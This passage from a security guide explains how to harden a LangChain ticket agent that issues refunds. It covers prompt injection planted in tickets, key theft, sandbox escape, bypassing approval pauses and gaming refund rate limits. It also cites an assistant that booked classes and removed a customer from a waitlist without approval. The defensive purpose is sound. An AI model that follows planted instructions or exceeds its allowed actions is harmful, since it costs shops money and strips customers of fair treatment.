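Staff requests need a further rule, because an instruction planted in a ticket would otherwise run with the manager's rights, as in n8n. David C passes on a suggestion from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The ticket agent can follow this by taking `customer_id` from the ticket's author, even when a manager starts the run. It should then handle one ticket per run, because tickets from two customers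 have no single author whose rights the run could use.

The same check also blocks honest people. Someone who received the kettle as a gift has no order under their own name, and a customer without an account has no identity for the tool to check, so those tickets have to go to an employee. The check also doesn't stop customers from making false claims about their own orders.

### Run generated code in a container or virtual machine

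The ticket agent has no need to run code that a model wrote, so the shop should remove any tool that does. If staff later want the agent to analyse a sales table in Python, a separate service can start a fresh container for each calculation:

```text
docker run --rm -i --network none --read-only --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges --user 65534 \
  --memory 256m --pids-limit 64 calculator
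```

The container has no network access, cannot change its own files, and runs under an unprivileged account. Its memory and number of processes are limited. The service sends in the table and the code, reads the answer, and stops the container after a few seconds. The agent must not have access to Docker's control socket, because a program that can start any container can usually take over the host.

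A container shares the host's operating system kernel, so a kernel flaw or a careless setting may still let code escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel and is harder to escape, so it is probably the better choice for strangers' code, even though it takes longer to start and uses more memory. Neither ensures that the code's answer is correct, so the refund service should not pay an amount merely because the calculator returned it.

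### Restrict outgoing connections

By default, a program in a Docker container can usually connect to any address on the internet. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the UK's NCSC advises blocking connections by default and using an allowlist or a service-aware proxy to permit only the necessary ones. The ticket agent needs five destinations: the order database, the refund service, the label flow, the mail service and the model provider. The developer can put the agent on an internal Docker network with no route to the internet and add a proxy that forwards requests only to the model provider.

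This would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM versions from sending the agent's keys to the attackers' address. It would also stop a program that an intruder planted from fetching more tools.

An attacker can still send data through a permitted destination. A proxy that checks only the provider's name would let an attacker send stolen data to their own account with that provider, so the proxy should also attach the shop's key and discard any other. Email needs a separate restriction because the agent has to write to people outside the shop. If the reply tool takes a ticket number instead of an address, the mail service can look up the customer's address, and an attacker who plants an instruction cannot choose the recipient.

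The allowlist takes regular work. A model provider may change its addresses, and a new tool will fail until somebody adds its destination. The agent's server can no longer download packages, so the shop has to install them on a separate build server.

### Move the keys out of the agent

Any code in the agent's process can read its environment variables, so the shop can move the payment key into a small refund service that runs under another account, ideally on another machine. The agent sends the service an order number, a ticket number and an amount, and only the service calls the payment provider. The outgoing proxy holds the model key in the same way.

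An intruder who controls the agent can then steal neither key, but can still request refunds from the refund service. The service should treat every request as if an attacker had written it, and look up the ticket's author in the ticket database instead of accepting a name from the agent. This limits an intruder to orders whose owners have an open ticket.

This gives the shop two more programs to maintain. Putting the keys in one place also makes that place a better target, as with LiteLLM's gateway, so the refund service should have few dependencies and no access to the model.

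### Restrict who can write saved state

The checkpoints should be in their own database, where only the agent's account can write. The page where staff look up old conversations gets a read-only login and a fixed list of search fields. After testing strict mode on a copy of the old conversations, the developer also turns it on with `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK`.

These settings make it harder for an outsider to plant a false checkpoint. They don't help if the attacker already controls the agent, because the agent has to write checkpoints. The refund service therefore keeps its own list of past refunds.

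### Set refund limits outside the agent

The refund service checks that the amount is a positive number of at most 50 euros and no more than the customer paid, less any earlier refund. It returns money only to the card that paid, and it accepts at most 20 refunds an hour. Those limits cap the loss:

- One hour: 20 refunds × 50 euros = 1,000 euros.
- Three hours before anyone notices: 3 × 1,000 euros = 3,000 euros.

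The figures are illustrative, and the calculation holds only if the service counts all refunds from the preceding 60 minutes, across all conversations. If it keeps a separate count for each conversation, an attacker with ten tickets gets ten times the allowance. If it resets the count on the hour, an attacker can request 20 refunds at 13:59 and another 20 at 14:00, and take 2,000 euros in two minutes.

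Detecting an attack sooner may not reduce the loss, because an attacker can use the whole hourly refund allowance in the first minute. Noticing after half an hour still costs 1,000 euros. If the service also requires three minutes between refunds, half an hour costs about 500 euros.

A good limit depends on how many refunds the shop normally issues. If its busiest hour brings eight, a limit of 20 an hour is more than enough for normal trade, but a product recall could bring more than 20 requests within minutes and leave honest customers waiting. An attacker could also use up the limit just to block other people's refunds. Larger refunds go to an employee, who issues them without the agent.

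The label flow needs its own limits, such as one label per order and 30 an hour. At six euros a label, that would cap the loss at 180 euros an hour.

### Require approval above 20 euros

LangChain can pause an agent before a tool call until a person decides. LangChain's *Human in the loop* explains how to make the pause depend on the arguments. In this version, refunds of up to 20 euros go through and larger ones wait:

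```python
def needs_approval(request):
    return request.tool_call["args"]["amount"] > 20

approval = HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(
    interrupt_on={
        "issue_refund": {
            "allowed_decisions": ["approve", "reject"],
            "when": needs_approval,
        },
    },
    interrupt_mode="per_call",
)
```

The developer adds `approval` to the agent's middleware, the code that runs around each model or tool call. The checkpointer has to save to a persistent database, or a restart would lose the waiting refunds.

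If the employee rejects every false claim above 20 euros, an attacker can take at most 20 × 20 = 400 euros an hour, or 1,200 in three hours. If the employee approves everything, the loss returns to 1,000 euros an hour.

| Situation | Loss in one hour | Loss in three hours |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 1,000 euros | 3,000 euros |
| Approval above 20 euros, all false claims rejected | 400 euros | 1,200 euros |
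| Approval above 20 euros, half of false claims approved | 500 euros | 1,500 euros |
| Approval above 20 euros, all false claims approved | 1,000 euros | 3,000 euros |

The half-approved row gives the average loss from 20 requests of 50 euros each, assuming that a rejected request uses up one of the hour's 20 places. The larger claims then bring in more than 400 euros an hour only if the employee approves over 40% of them. If the employee approves a smaller share, the attacker does better by asking for 20 euros each time, and the shop would save more by lowering the threshold than by asking the employee to check more carefully. At a threshold of ten euros, the loss would be 200 euros an hour, but more customers would have to wait.

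An attacker could also split a 50-euro claim into refunds of 20, 20 and 10 euros on the same order. The refund service should allow one automatic refund per order and require approval for any other.

Several details in LangChain's instructions matter when money is involved:

- LangChain runs the `when` function again after the decision. If the result has changed to false, the tool runs and LangChain ignores the decision, even a rejection. Suppose a 45-euro refund is waiting and somebody raises the threshold from 20 to 50 euros. The employee rejects the refund, and the agent requests it anyway.
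- A `respond` decision sends the employee's message to the model as a successful result. An employee who uses it to refuse a refund may cause the agent to tell the customer that the money is on its way. The code above doesn't offer that option.
- In the older "batched" mode, the application has to return decisions in the same order as the requests. The per-call mode matches each decision to a request by its identifier, but requires LangChain 1.4.6 or later.
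- If the application sends several decisions together and one is invalid, the other tools may run while their requests still appear to be waiting. Answering again runs them twice. The refund service can prevent a double payment by refusing a request identifier that it has already handled.

LangChain pauses only the tools that the developer lists, so a new tool runs without approval until somebody adds it. The pause also happens inside the agent's process. It stops a misled model, but an intruder who runs code in that process can skip it and call the refund service. The approval page should therefore send each approval directly to the refund service, which rejects any refund above 20 euros without one.

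Human approval is useful even when no attacker is involved. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had approved neither action, and the assistant could not undo the removal. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) responded by recommending that a person review and approve what agents do. Requiring approval for every irreversible action is hard in practice. A sent email can't be taken back, but approving every reply could take an employee as much work as writing it. For routine messages, the shop can use fixed templates in which the agent fills in only the order number and status.

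### Log tool calls and prepare to stop the agent

The log should record the time, the ticket and its author, the tool, the arguments, the result and any approval for each tool call. The refund service, label flow and mail service write these entries, because an intruder who controls the agent could falsify a log kept by the agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete them.

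David C suggests watching for failed calls, since attackers usually need several attempts to get their wording right. The shop could set an alarm for five refused refunds in an hour. An attempt that the model ignores produces no failed call, so the shop also has to keep the tickets and the model's output. Blocked outgoing connections are also worth an alarm, because the agent has only five permitted destinations and a request for any other is either a mistake or an attack. The NCSC's November advice adds tripwires in places no legitimate user would go. The shop could create a fake order that belongs to no customer and set an alarm for anyone looking it up.

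An alarm helps only if somebody can stop the agent. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" at once, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. In the shop, the person on duty revokes the agent's token at the refund service, turns off the label flow and blocks the proxy. They also have to reject the refunds awaiting approval, because LangChain keeps unanswered requests and an employee could approve them the next day. The shop then replaces every credential the agent could reach.

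Logs contain customers' names and complaints, so the shop has to protect the logs and delete them after a set time. Logs also can't prevent a loss, such as the 1,000 euros a refund attack takes in its first minute. After several incidents with AI models in the summer of 2026, NCSC technology chief Ollie Whitehouse warned that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

### Where LangChain and the government agencies differ

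LangChain's security policy is based on limited permissions, the assumption that a model may misuse any access it has, and several layers of defence. Its advice on read-only logins and containers matches the government guidance. The policy leaves out expiring credentials, logs and a way to stop the agent, all of which the agencies recommend. A developer who followed only LangChain's policy would carry out most of the first half of this example but little of the second.

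The sources disagree most about which tasks to give an agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider simpler solutions for repetitive work. LangChain describes how to give agents access to databases and outside services but sets no such limit. David C takes a middle position, arguing that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. On a strict reading of the joint guidance, an agent that handles customer records and pays refunds is probably unsuitable. The shop could comply by having the agent draft refunds and an employee issue all of them, but this would save less staff time.

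Accounts of the NCSC's August advice differ on sandboxes. Professional Security reports that organisations should always run agents in one, while Infosecurity Magazine says the recommendation is for higher-risk uses. LangChain only asks developers to consider sandboxing. The NCSC plans to replace its interim advice with formal guidance. It also warns against relying solely on safeguards in a model or framework. That warning applies to LangChain's approval pause and is a good reason to enforce the refund limits outside the model and framework.

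The agencies also disagree about using models to check other models. The joint guidance recommends filters for prompt injection, a second agent to check new tasks against policy, and approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes. David C, who works for one of the agencies that signed it, is wary of filters that block known attacks and prefers fixed rules outside the model. Fixed rules are the better choice for refunds because a 50-euro limit applies regardless of the ticket's wording, while the same text may mislead both models that read it.

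The joint guidance draws on NIST and on OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, mostly by referring readers to their existing documents. It recommends NIST's Zero Trust Architecture and follows the same approach in its own advice to check identity and permission at every request. It recommends OWASP's work for threat modelling, but warns that OWASP's 2025 list for language models focuses on the models and may miss attacks specific to agents. OWASP has since published a separate list for agents, which the guidance also lists as a resource.

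Some of the official advice is too demanding for a small shop. The joint guidance recommends certificates on both sides of every connection between an agent and a service, and cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code. It is written for governments and critical infrastructure operators as well as ordinary companies. A shop with one agent and four services can start with separate tokens, and should spend its time on the refund service first.

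### Evidence on approval fatigue and field tests

Approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests out of habit after seeing many harmless ones, could undo the gain from the 20-euro threshold. Neither LangChain's instructions nor the joint guidance gives a figure for how often reviewers approve harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues argue that people avoid or switch off security measures that burden them too much, which is plausible but doesn't show how often reviewers make this mistake.

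Suppose the shop issues 30 refunds a day, 12 of them above 20 euros, and a proper check takes two minutes. Reviewing the 12 takes 24 minutes a day, while reviewing all 30 would take an hour. To estimate how often the employee approves false claims, the manager can occasionally add one to the queue, with payment disabled, and count the approvals. Three approvals out of 20 would be 15%, well below the 40% at which large claims become the attacker's better choice. With only 20 test claims, though, the true rate could easily be twice as high as the estimate.

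What the employee sees probably matters too, because a model that has followed a planted instruction may also write a convincing reason for the refund. The approval page should show the order total, delivery status and earlier refunds from the shop's own records, beside the customer's original words. In LangChain, the developer can supply a function that fetches these details and writes the description for each request.

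None of the official guidance reports a field trial comparing organisations that used these measures with organisations that did not. Zhang and colleagues tested their design on benchmarks, and according to the joint guidance, current evaluations only partly reflect real deployments. Real incidents provide some evidence for individual measures. For example, LiteLLM's official Docker image escaped the March attack because its packages were pinned. The case for the full set of steps in the ticket agent rests on how the attacks work. An attacker cannot steal a key that isn't on the server, and a refund service limited to 20 requests an hour will refuse the 21st, whatever caused the model to send it.

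### Settings for the ticket agent

The "usual default" column describes the shop's original installation where a product has no default of its own. The amounts are illustrative.

| Setting | Usual default | Hardened value | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node-RED editor | No login, open on all IPv4 interfaces | Login, staff network only | A stranger deploys a flow that runs commands |
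| Self-hosted LangGraph server | No built-in login | Login in front of it | A stranger searches saved conversations |
| Database login | One account with full access | `order_reader`, four columns, read-only | A misled model changes orders or reads addresses |
| Rights check | At login or start-up | In the tool, on every call | A customer reads or refunds another person's order |
| Generated code | Same process as the agent | No such tool, or a container without a network | Model-written code takes over the server |
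| Outgoing connections | Any address | Five destinations | Malware sends out keys |
| Email recipient | An argument the model fills in | The ticket author's address | A planted instruction sends data to an outsider |
| Payment and model keys | The agent's environment variables | Refund service and proxy | Code in the agent's process steals the keys |
| `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK` | Not set | `true` | A forged checkpoint builds an unknown object |
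| Refund limits | None | 50 euros each, 20 in any 60 minutes | A misled model drains the account |
| Approval | None | Above 20 euros, enforced by the refund service | Large false claims go through unseen |
| Tool-call log | Written by the agent | Written by the services, closed to the agent | An intruder hides the attack |
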